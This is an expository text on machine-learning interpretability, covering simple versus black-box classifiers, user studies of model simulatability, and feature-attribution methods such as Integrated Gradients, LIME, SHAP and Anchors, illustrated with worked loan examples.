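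Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. It uses more than 130 factors, yet on the Broward County data its error rates are similar to those of the CORELS list above. With that many entries, if clerks get 1 percent wrong and the mistakes are independent, about 73 percent of forms will contain at least one mistake. Even someone who knew the true facts and the exact formula would mispredict some of those outputs. COMPAS is an imperfect example of an inscrutable model, because experts designed it and Rudin says it would be interpretable if its owner published it.

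The argument for simple models depends on their being accurate enough. Rudin reports that for data with meaningful features, such as a table of applicants' debts and payments, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex and simple classifiers. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms that Rudin's team tried differed in accuracy by at most 1 percent. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing these errors improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm did. In 2018, FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box for predicting credit defaults and then explain it. An additive model that needed no separate explanation did just as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

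Rudin suggests that model multiplicity, which makes a classifier's outputs hard to deduce, also makes simple models easier to find. If the data allow a great many models of nearly equal accuracy, there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. This is a reason to look for a simple model, though one may not exist for a particular problem.

Finding an accurate interpretable model can also take a lot of computation and expertise. Trying every possible rule list could take longer than the age of the universe even for a fairly small dataset, though CORELS rules out most of them mathematically and solved the Broward County problem in under a minute. Developers also need to know the subject well enough to choose meaningful features. Companies have less incentive to do this work, because they can charge for each use of a secret model but would struggle to charge for three published rules.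 Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid black boxes wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

### What does simplicity cost in accuracy?

*Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) accepts that simple models are sometimes as accurate as complex ones, but says that using only simple models is "often a severe limitation". Images and text are the clearest cases. The brightness of one pixel is almost no evidence of whether a photograph shows a husky, because the dog may be anywhere in the picture. A classifier has to use combinations of many pixels, which a model that adds up one-feature functions cannot represent. Text has the same problem to a lesser degree, because the effect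 of one word can depend on the others.

Rudin concedes that sparsity makes no sense for pixels, and for images suggests a different kind of interpretable model, a neural network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the head of a typical blue jay, and adds up weighted similarities for each bird species. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. A person can follow the final sum, and the similarities do determine the output. But a neural network computes the similarities, so a birdwatcher with a new photograph still has to guess them.

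Recent studies of tabular data have found that simple models sometimes perform nearly as well as complex ones and sometimes much worse. *XNNTab* (2025) compares logistic regression and a decision tree with XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, on seven datasets. It reports macro F1, a score averaged over the categories that equals 1 if the classifier makes no errors. On five datasets, the better of the two simple models scored within 0.05 of XGBoost. On the other two, it scored 0.10 and 0.19 lower. The choice of simple model could matter even more. On one dataset, XGBoost scored 0.97 and the decision tree 0.93, but logistic regression scored only 0.36.

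A developer can't easily tell in advance which simple model will do well. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, 79 of them for classification. In classification, no method was reliably better than the rest, and a dataset's measurable properties did not predict which method would do best. Methods that search for especially compact models took much longer to train.

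According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose the most accuracy when the right answer depends on interactions among many features, but they remain competitive on tabular data, especially when there are few training examples. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) notes that additive models made from neural networks often lag behind XGBoost. However, Billa and colleagues say that *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) found strong evidence against a trade-off between performance and interpretability.

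Simpler models therefore seem to lose little accuracy on many tables and a lot on some, which makes Rudin's milder proposal sensible. A lender can train both kinds of model on its own data and see how much accuracy it would lose by using the simpler one. However, these studies don't measure how much easier the simpler model's outputs would be to predict. Billa and colleagues, for example, used the number of features or the size of the tree as a stand-in for interpretability, and did not test whether people could predict the outputs.

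### The apartment experiments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. A linear model estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York. One version used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The other version used six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some participants saw their version's weights, and others saw only its estimates. The researchers chose test apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price, so the groups differed in little besides how the model looked.

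In the first experiment, 1,250 people studied ten apartments and then judged twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed the model's price estimate, saw that estimate and then gave their own. A fifth group worked without a model. The second experiment repeated this with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused participants. The results were much the same.

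People who saw the two-feature model predicted its estimates best. Those who saw the eight-feature model predicted worst, worse even than people who saw no weights. In a pilot study for a later experiment, people who saw the two-feature model also made first guesses that were closer to the model's estimates before seeing them, apparently because they had memorised the two weights and started using them.

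But predicting the model better did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature model followed it no more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature model, and participants would have done better on average by accepting the model's estimates.

Seeing the weights also made people worse at correcting a large error. The model gave a very high price to a test apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, because it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms no matter how few bedrooms there were. People who could see the weights stayed closer to this price than people who could not. The researchers suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. People who saw the weights may also have been influenced by their own accurate guess of the model's price. Those who could not see the weights tended to underestimate the model's price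 for such apartments, apparently because they assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout. This mistake may have helped them arrive at a more sensible price of their own.

The two later experiments tested this account. In the third, 1,000 people priced every apartment themselves before they saw any model, and showing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting the error. In the fourth, 800 people used the two-feature model without being asked to guess its estimate. Seeing the weights again made people worse at correcting the price of two odd apartments. But when a message in red warned participants about the unusual number of bedrooms and bathrooms, those who saw the weights and those who didn't showed no significant difference.

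This model estimated prices, not categories, but a linear classifier computes the same kind of weighted sum before applying its threshold. If the apartment model had to sort homes into those above and below $1 million, anyone who could predict its prices could also predict its categories. Many cases would be easier, since a guess could be off by $200,000 and still be on the right side of the threshold. But a model whose weights were hidden would be harder to learn from examples, because each example would show only a category. Seeing the weights could therefore help more or less with a classifier than with the price model, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list classification among the tasks that still need testing. The apartment model also had only two features, far fewer than a text classifier has, and Arora and colleagues found that people could barely predict even a linear text classifier.

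The eight-feature result may be partly due to an oddity of that model, which gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms to compensate for correlations with other features. Some participants may have thought this was a mistake. Still, the people who struggled had only eight weights to work with and could see the complete formula on the screen.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down?

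The apartment experiments varied only the number of features and whether people saw the weights. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, looked more closely at what makes a set of rules hard to use. They recruited 600 people for six experiments and kept the 452 who passed the practice questions and met the other criteria. Participants saw some facts about an alien, a set of rules and a recommendation, and had to say whether the recommendation followed from the rules. Half the experiments were about recipes and half about medicine. The aliens ensured that nobody could use prior knowledge. The table shows how much each change added to the time people took to answer correctly:

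| Change to the rules | Recipes (seconds) | Medicine (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 |
| One more term in the recommendation part of a rule | +1.3 | +1.7 |
| One more new concept | +8.4 | +4.6 |
| One more repetition of a condition | +2.4 | +2.1 |
| Writing concepts out instead of defining them separately | −15.3 | −11.8 |

New concepts slowed people most. For example, one line might define "windy" as the alien either checking the news or coughing, and a later rule would then use the word "windy". People were faster and happier when the rule itself spelled out "checking the news or coughing" in one longer line, although the researchers had expected the definitions to save time. Inventing categories such as "unstable finances" just to make rules look shorter may therefore make a rule list harder to use.

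Accuracy changed much less than speed. Narayanan and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy first and had excluded people who made mistakes during practice, so difficulty mostly slowed participants down. In ordinary work, where people are in a hurry, the same difficulty could cause errors instead. The task was also easier than forward simulation, since participants only had to check a recommendation, not produce one.

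### Hard questions about readable models

Someone who can compute every output of a classifier by hand may still be unable to answer simple questions about it. A rejected applicant might ask which facts were enough to settle the decision, or what is the least they would have to change to get a different one. Researchers call the answer to the first question a sufficient reason, meaning a set of features that guarantees the output whatever the values of the others. They call the answer to the second a contrastive reason. Both would help people predict other cases. For example, if debt and late payments are a sufficient reason for one rejection, every applicant with the same debt and late payments will also be rejected.

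Computer scientists have studied how long such questions take to answer as models grow. They call a problem intractable if, under standard assumptions, any method that solves every instance needs an amount of time that grows impractically fast as the instances get larger.

Even when a classifier's weights are easy to read, a simple question about it can be hard to answer. Suppose a linear classifier has 81 yes-or-no features with whole-number weights, and a threshold of 1,000,000. One feature, owning a phone, has a weight of 1. It can affect the output only if the weights of some combination of the other features add up to exactly 999,999. There are about $10^{24}$ combinations, and checking a billion per second would take 38 million years. Other methods are faster, but no known method stays fast for every set of weights as the features multiply and the weights grow longer. If all the weights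 are small whole numbers, as in a point system, a computer can answer quickly by listing the possible totals.

Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, proved results of this kind for additive models. If each feature has only a few possible values, a computer can quickly find the smallest sufficient reason by ranking the features according to how far each could move the score. Checking whether a feature ever affects a classifier's output is intractable in the same setting. For features with a continuous range, even finding the smallest sufficient reason is intractable if the curves come from neural networks or combinations of trees. Some of the difficulty comes from the threshold that turns a score into a category. Shapley values, a common measure of how much each feature contributes, are quick to compute for some additive models that output a number, but intractable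 when the same models output a category. Rounding the weights or grouping a feature's values into a few ranges makes several of these problems tractable.

Trees and rules have similar limits. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is intractable even for a single decision tree. Finding one with no unnecessary features is easy, though another might be smaller. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, show that even this easier task is intractable for rule lists and rule sets. To confirm that certain facts guarantee a rejection, one has to prove that no combination of the remaining facts would change the output, and the rules can overlap in too many ways to check them one at a time.

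Combining simple models makes their output harder to explain. In an ensemble, several models vote on the output. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, proved that with only two linear models, it is intractable to check whether a given set of features is enough to determine the output, or to find the smallest change that would alter it. A single linear model has a clear order of importance for its features, but a feature that matters a lot to one model may hardly matter to the other, so no single ranking works for both. Most of the questions they studied remain tractable for a small, fixed number of decision trees, so they recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones. This advice is meant for computers that produce explanations, and people who have to follow the trees themselves might prefer many shallow ones.

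Questions about a whole model are sometimes easier to answer than questions about one case. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) considers sets of features that determine the output with high probability rather than certainty. For a decision tree, finding such a set with no unnecessary features is intractable for a single input but tractable for the average over all inputs.

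These results all concern the hardest cases as models grow, so they don't apply to very small models. The five-item point system allows at most 32 combinations of answers, so a person could list them all on one sheet of paper and answer any of these questions by checking the list. An additive model with fifty curves may be just as readable one curve at a time, but nobody could list all its input combinations.

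## How do explanations that score each feature work?

A feature attribution is a number that scores a feature's contribution to one output. Even for a linear classifier, there is more than one way to calculate it. The invented lender's applicant with six good accounts and two late payments scores 12 − 6 = 6. An explanation could report the weights, 2 and −3, which are the effects of one more good account or one more late payment. It could also report the products, 12 and −6, which are the points each feature added to this applicant's score. Both sets of numbers are correct, but late payments matter more by the weights and good accounts matter more by the products.

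A neural network has no such fixed weights, because its features interact. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods for producing attributions despite this.

### Gradients and saliency maps

A gradient is the closest thing a network has to a weight. For feature $i$, it is the rate at which the score $s$ changes when that feature changes very slightly and the others stay the same:

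$$g_i(x) = \frac{\partial s(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear classifier this equals $w_i$ for every input. In a network it varies from input to input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to explain image classifiers. Close to a given photograph $x_0$, the network behaves almost like a linear classifier whose weights are the gradients at $x_0$:

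$$s(x) \approx s(x_0) + \sum_i g_i(x_0)\,(x_i - x_{0,i})$$

A single backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel. Simonyan and colleagues dropped the signs, kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel, and displayed the result as an image called a saliency map. The map is brightest where a small change to the pixel would change the score most.

These maps do contain information about where an object is. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition, although they had trained their network only with category labels. With five guesses per image, their method failed on 46.4 percent of images, compared with 29.9 percent for the winner, which was trained on examples of correct boxes.

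But a gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, so it can be 0 for a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one feature, whose score rises from 0 to 1 as the feature rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. If the feature is 2, the gradient is 0, but setting the feature to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0.

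### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy was to average the gradient over a range of inputs. The user picks a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as an entirely black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages each feature's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that feature has moved:

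$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial s\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-feature example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average gradient is 1/2 and the feature moves by 2, so its attribution is 1/2 × 2 = 1, which equals the whole change in the score.

A computer approximates the integral with a sum over equally spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5 percent of the integral. The user can check the approximation by summing the attributions, because the exact attributions add up to the score of the input minus the score of the baseline.

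One paper applied the method to a network that reads a question and classifies the type of answer it calls for. Most of the attributions made sense, such as "how many" counting toward a numeric answer, but the name "Charles" counted toward a yes-or-no answer. A person could use a pattern like this to predict an error, after checking it by swapping in another name.

### LIME

Both of these methods need access to a network's gradients. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs only the ability to run the classifier on inputs of its own making. It trains a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the classifier near one input:

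1. Divide the input into parts a person can recognise, such as the words of an email or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of parts deleted or greyed out.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its score.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance $D$ from the original, $\pi(z) = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$.
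5. Fit a linear model that uses no more than $K$ of the parts, and report its coefficients.

The fit in the last step minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\big(s(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

where $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros that records which parts it kept, and $g$ is the linear model. In 2016, with 5,000 copies, this took under three seconds on a laptop for a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees, while explaining one output of a large image network took about ten minutes.

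Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94 percent accuracy. The explanation for one message gave large coefficients to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", all words from the message's header. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. Anyone who knew this could expect the classifier to do worse on messages from other sources.

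LIME can't describe a pattern if the parts of the input it alters don't capture that pattern. For example, if a classifier calls a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tint, greying out patches won't reveal this. And if the classifier's score is highly nonlinear near the input, no linear model will fit it well there. The linear model's error on the altered copies gives some warning of this.

For tables of numbers, the parts are ranges of values. According to *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), the default is to split each feature into four ranges at the quartiles of the training data and record whether a copy falls in the same range as the original. The coefficient for debt therefore describes the effect of being in the original applicant's debt range, and a reader who takes it as the effect of one more dollar of debt will misjudge other applicants.

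### SHAP

SHAP adapts a method from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. Let $v(S)$ be the average output when the features in the set $S$ have this applicant's values and the others vary as they do in the data. With $n$ features in all, forming the set $N$, the SHAP value of feature $i$ is

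$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The formula is easier to follow as a procedure. We start with no information about the applicant, so our best guess is the average output. We then reveal the features one at a time in random order and note how much each one changes the average. A feature's SHAP value is the average change it makes over all possible orders. The fraction in the formula is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$.

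In every order, the changes lead from the average output, with nothing revealed, to the actual output, with everything revealed. The SHAP values therefore satisfy

$$\sum_i \phi_i = s(x) - \text{average output}$$

This property is called completeness. Integrated Gradients has it too, but uses the output at the baseline instead of the average. If the user repeats the calculation for many baselines, it uses a true average. LIME's coefficients don't have to add up to any particular value.

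For a linear classifier with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, $w_i(x_i - \text{average of } x_i)$. If the invented lender's applicants have one late payment on average, an applicant with none gets +3 for late payments. Late payments would then be listed among the reasons for approval, which might surprise a reader.

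Computing the formula exactly is slow. Twenty features have 1,048,576 subsets, and each needs its own average, so most software estimates the values from a sample. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's version for arbitrary models, resembles LIME. It also switches features on and off and fits a linear model, but it chooses the weights so that the coefficients are Shapley values.

Lundberg and Lee also proved that, for a given definition of a missing feature, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The attributions must be complete, a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall when the model changes in a way that never lowers that feature's effect. Integrated Gradients rests on a similar theorem with different conditions, and the two methods can give different attributions. Suppose the score is the smaller of two features, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input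 is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives the first feature the full 1 point, because it is the smaller one all along the path. Shapley values give each feature 1/2, because neither raises the score without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result seems "somewhat subjective".

### A loan worked by hand

Suppose a lender approves a loan if at least two of three conditions hold: a steady income, a long credit history and a guarantor. An applicant meets all three. Count approval as 1 and rejection as 0, and assume that the eight possible combinations are equally common. Four of the eight lead to approval, so the average output is 1/2.

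Now reveal the applicant's conditions one by one. With one condition known to hold, the application fails only if both of the others are missing, which happens in one case out of four, so the average rises to 3/4. A second condition guarantees approval and raises it to 1. The third adds nothing. Each condition is equally likely to come first, second or third, so its SHAP value is

$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 0 = \tfrac{1}{6}$$

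The three values add up to 1/2, which is the output of 1 minus the average of 1/2.

A LIME-style fit that weights all eight cases equally produces different numbers. The classifier approves three of the four applicants with a steady income but only one of the four without it, so the coefficient for steady income is 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5. By symmetry, the other two conditions also have coefficients of 0.5, and the intercept is −0.25.

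A reader who sees three equal positive numbers will naturally and correctly conclude that the conditions matter equally and that each counts in the applicant's favour. Losing one condition changes nothing, and losing two turns approval into rejection. But the reader may wrongly conclude that losing the guarantor would make approval less likely, and that losing two conditions would do about twice as much harm as losing one. The table compares the lender's rule with the linear fit and with the guess of someone who starts at 1 and subtracts 1/6 for each missing condition.

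| Conditions met | Actual output | Linear fit | Subtracting 1/6 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.50 |

Someone who has the fit's intercept and predicts approval above 0.5 will be right in all eight cases. The fit works this well because the lender's rule only counts conditions, and a linear classifier can count. Someone who subtracts sixths never gets below 0.5, and so has no reason to expect any rejection. Subtracting is an easy mistake to make, but SHAP values divide up one output and don't describe what happens when a feature changes. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that a positive value from a method like SHAP does not guarantee that raising the feature would raise the output.

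The scores also change from one applicant to the next. For someone with a steady income and a long history but no guarantor, the same calculation gives 1/3 for the income, 1/3 for the history and −1/6 for the missing guarantor. The lender approves both people, but a steady income scores twice as high in the second explanation.

Gradients need a score that changes smoothly, which a yes-or-no rule doesn't have. One smooth formula that matches the rule in all eight cases is

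$$s = x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3 - 2x_1x_2x_3$$

where each $x$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. For the applicant who meets all three, every gradient is 0. This is correct, because weakening one condition slightly would make almost no difference, but a reader could take it to mean that none of the conditions matters. Integrated Gradients, starting from an applicant who meets no conditions, gives each condition 1/3.

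### Choices that change the numbers

Each condition has now received scores of 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 0.5 for the same loan, all calculated correctly. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution depends on assumptions, and that anyone who publishes attributions should publish those assumptions with them.

The baseline can change the ranking of the features as well as their scores. Suppose we compute Shapley values for the loan by comparing the applicant with one other person instead of the average. If that person meets no conditions, each condition gets 1/3. If they have only a steady income, income gets 0 because both people have it, and the other two conditions get 1/2 each. If they have a steady income and a long history, all three conditions get 0 because the lender would approve them too. Averaging over all eight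 comparisons gives each condition 1/6 again.

If the baseline for an image is black, Integrated Gradients always gives black pixels a score of 0, because it multiplies by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. If a classifier recognised a breed of dog by its black coat, the map would leave the blackest parts of the coat blank. Sundararajan and colleagues note that an image of random noise would also represent the absence of an object, though black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

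LIME's results depend on which altered copies it makes and how it weights them. In the loan example, a fit that includes only applicants who differ from the original in at most one condition gives every condition a coefficient of 0, because the lender approves all of those applicants. A fit that includes all the copies gives coefficients of 0.32 if each missing condition divides a copy's weight by four, and 0.5 if all copies have equal weight. Each fit is the best one for the copies and weights it used, but a reader who doesn't know what those were cannot tell how far from the original applicant the explanation still applies.

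The copies are also random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. Because of sampling noise, even a feature that the model ignores may not get a coefficient of exactly zero, according to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020).

Limiting the number of features shown makes an explanation easier to read but can hide an important feature. If LIME can report only two features for the loan, it has to leave out one of three equally important conditions at random. If it leaves out the guarantor, the reader will think guarantors don't matter, although having one determines the outcome for the half of all applicants who meet exactly one of the other two conditions.

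Features are harder to score when they are correlated. The lender in the earlier example sends a reminder letter after every late payment. Suppose someone has two late payments and two letters, when the average is one of each, and scores three points below average. To find the effect of late payments alone, one can vary the number of letters independently of late payments, which gives a marginal value, or allow only combinations that occur in the data, which gives a conditional value.

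With marginal values, late payments and letters get attributions of −3 and 0 in the version of the classifier that has those weights, and +2 and −5 in the equally accurate version that has those weights. With conditional values, both features get −1.5 in both versions, because in the data either number can be inferred from the other.

Marginal values would help someone predict what happens if the lender stops sending letters, because they differ between versions of the model that would then behave differently. But they depend on the model's output for impossible applicants, such as one with two late payments and no letters, and no training example shows what that output should be. Conditional values avoid such cases but can credit a feature that the model doesn't use. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional values, then suggest assuming that features are independent to make the calculation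 manageable. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes the marginal version as widely used.

### How often do the methods disagree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same output, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers, since different methods use different scales. They cared about which features scored highest, in what order, and with which sign.

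The researchers then compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the feature's value, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. One test used a neural network that predicted defendants' COMPAS risk category from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of features were negatively correlated for some defendants, so features that one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other. The methods disagreed more on a classifier of news articles, where the features are words. Most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position.

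For images, how closely the methods agreed depended on the size of the parts they scored. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both scored whole patches, agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of this disagreement follows from the methods' definitions. In Krishna and colleagues' tests on tabular data, the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and the gradient times the feature's value agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. For example, the invented lender's gradients are 2 and −3, but multiplying them by the features' values gives 12 and −6, which reverses their order by magnitude. Integrated Gradients gives the same products for a linear classifier with a baseline of zero. A user who knew that the gradient measures the effect of a small change,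 and the product measures a feature's contribution to the total, would not have to choose between them.

Users do not seem to reason this way. When Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to another group of researchers and practitioners, 86 percent of the responses either relied on a rule of thumb, such as favouring a particular method, or came from people who did not know how to decide. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that included it.

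A later paper, *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), proposes training the model itself so that explanation methods agree more. This would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both mislead, as the equal numbers in the loan example do. *XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement as a clue to the model's behaviour that is worth displaying. Günther and colleagues attribute the disagreement more to the models' complexity than to the methods. Krishna and colleagues' results partly fit this view, since disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

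Researchers have proposed measures of how faithful each method is to the model, but *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares these measures on tabular data and finds that they also conflict. Even if everyone used the same method, attributions for equally good models could still conflict. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds such conflicts with SHAP, even when the models agree in their outputs.

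### What happens when the weights are random?

A saliency map that outlines a bird can look convincing even though an edge detector, which finds outlines without a classifier, can produce a similar picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) therefore tested whether maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting nearest the output and continuing until all the weights were random. After each step, they redrew the map and compared it with the original.

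The plain gradient's maps changed substantially, as did those of GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the gradients at a late layer of the network. Guided Backprop is a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. Its maps barely changed even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM and Guided Backprop, failed in the same way.

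With Integrated Gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after many layers had become random, and the ranking of the pixels stayed similar if one ignored the signs. With the signs included, the correlation between the rankings fell to about zero almost at once. Multiplying by the input explains much of this. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background gets 0 whatever the weights are, so the map traces the digit even if the network has learned nothing.

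In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95 percent of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided Backprop still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the output. An analyst could easily conclude from such a map that the network recognised digits.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images may have decided the outcome. If an image contains only a digit, a trained network's map should highlight the digit, and a random network's map may well do the same. They built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the category. Guided Backprop passed this test, because it highlighted only the espresso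 for the trained network but both halves for a random one.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems with the test. First, it gives better scores to maps that change more, so a map of random noise scores extremely well and plain gradients benefit from being noisy. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a lake in the background, no later layer can use it, so an accurate map should leave the lake blank both before and after the randomisation.

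Binder and colleagues also blurred parts of images to see whether the regions a map marked as important affected the output. Guided Backprop and layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that some of these researchers had helped develop, both did clearly better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. Guided Backprop had ranked below those two in the randomisation test. However, Sundararajan and colleagues had warned that tests of this kind are hard to interpret, since a network's score may fall simply because it has never seen an image damaged in this way.

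Given the replies, it is unsafe to rank methods by the randomisation test or to reject a method because it fails on a single task. But the replies don't refute the test's premise that a map should depend on the model, and Yona and Greenfeld say explicitly that a map that doesn't is useless for debugging the model. For the wolf classifier, a map that outlined the animal regardless of what the network had learned would hide the network's reliance on snow.

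## How do rules, altered cases, examples and simplified copies explain a classifier?

The scoring methods gave the loan applicant's three conditions equal scores, which didn't show which conditions were enough for approval or which losses would lead to rejection. Other explanations take the form of a rule, an altered case, a set of examples or a simplified copy of the whole classifier. In the loan example, any two of a steady income, a long credit history and a guarantor are enough for approval, and all eight combinations are equally common. The example is small enough to count how many outputs a reader could predict from each kind of explanation.

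### Anchors

An anchor is a rule that almost guarantees the output for any case that satisfies it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, describe a rule $A$ for an input $x$ by two numbers:

$$\text{precision}(A) = P\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies } A\big)$$

$$\text{coverage}(A) = P\big(z \text{ satisfies } A\big)$$

Here $f$ gives the classifier's output and $z$ is a randomly altered copy of the input. For the applicant who meets all three conditions, the rule "steady income" has a coverage of 1/2. Its precision is 3/4, because one in four applicants with a steady income meets neither of the other conditions. The rule "steady income and long credit history" covers only 1/4 of applicants, but its precision is 1.

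The user sets a minimum precision, usually 0.95, and the method looks for the rule with the largest coverage that reaches it:

1. Start with an empty rule, which covers every case.
2. Make candidate rules by adding one of the input's features at a time.
3. Estimate each candidate's precision by running the classifier on altered copies that satisfy it, with more copies for candidates that are hard to rank.
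4. Keep the most precise candidates (ten, in the original experiments) and extend each by another feature.
5. Stop when no longer rule could have more coverage than the best anchor found so far.

For the loan, the empty rule has a precision of 1/2, each single condition has 3/4, and each pair has 1, so the search returns one of three equally good pairs. Someone who knows only the anchor "steady income and long credit history" can predict two of the eight outputs. The anchor gives no prediction for the other six combinations, and it would be a mistake to expect rejection for all of them, since two also lead to approval.

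For text, the altered copies keep the words in the rule and replace others with words of the same part of speech. One classifier's positive output for "This movie is not bad" had the anchor "not" and "bad". A LIME explanation of the same output gave "not" a positive coefficient, which a reader might wrongly apply to "not good". The anchor avoids this mistake because it doesn't apply to "not good".

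Most anchors, however, apply to few cases. Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on new cases from three datasets, about income, reoffending and loans. For each combination of dataset and model, the anchors were right for at least 93 percent of the cases they covered, but an average anchor covered only 1 to 29 percent of all cases. Combining anchors can cover more, and in one test, ten anchors chosen to cover as many cases as possible covered about half. Inputs near the threshold are the hardest to cover, because almost any change could alter their output. For one man whose estimated probability of earning over $50,000 was 0.57, the anchor listed nine of his twelve features.

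An anchor with a precision below 1 can also fail when the population changes. Suppose that 90 percent of applicants have a long credit history and 90 percent have a guarantor, independently of each other. "Steady income" then has a precision of 0.99 and counts as an anchor. If the lender moves into a market where only 10 percent have each, the rule is right for only 19 percent of the people it covers. "Steady income and long credit history" is still right for everyone it covers.

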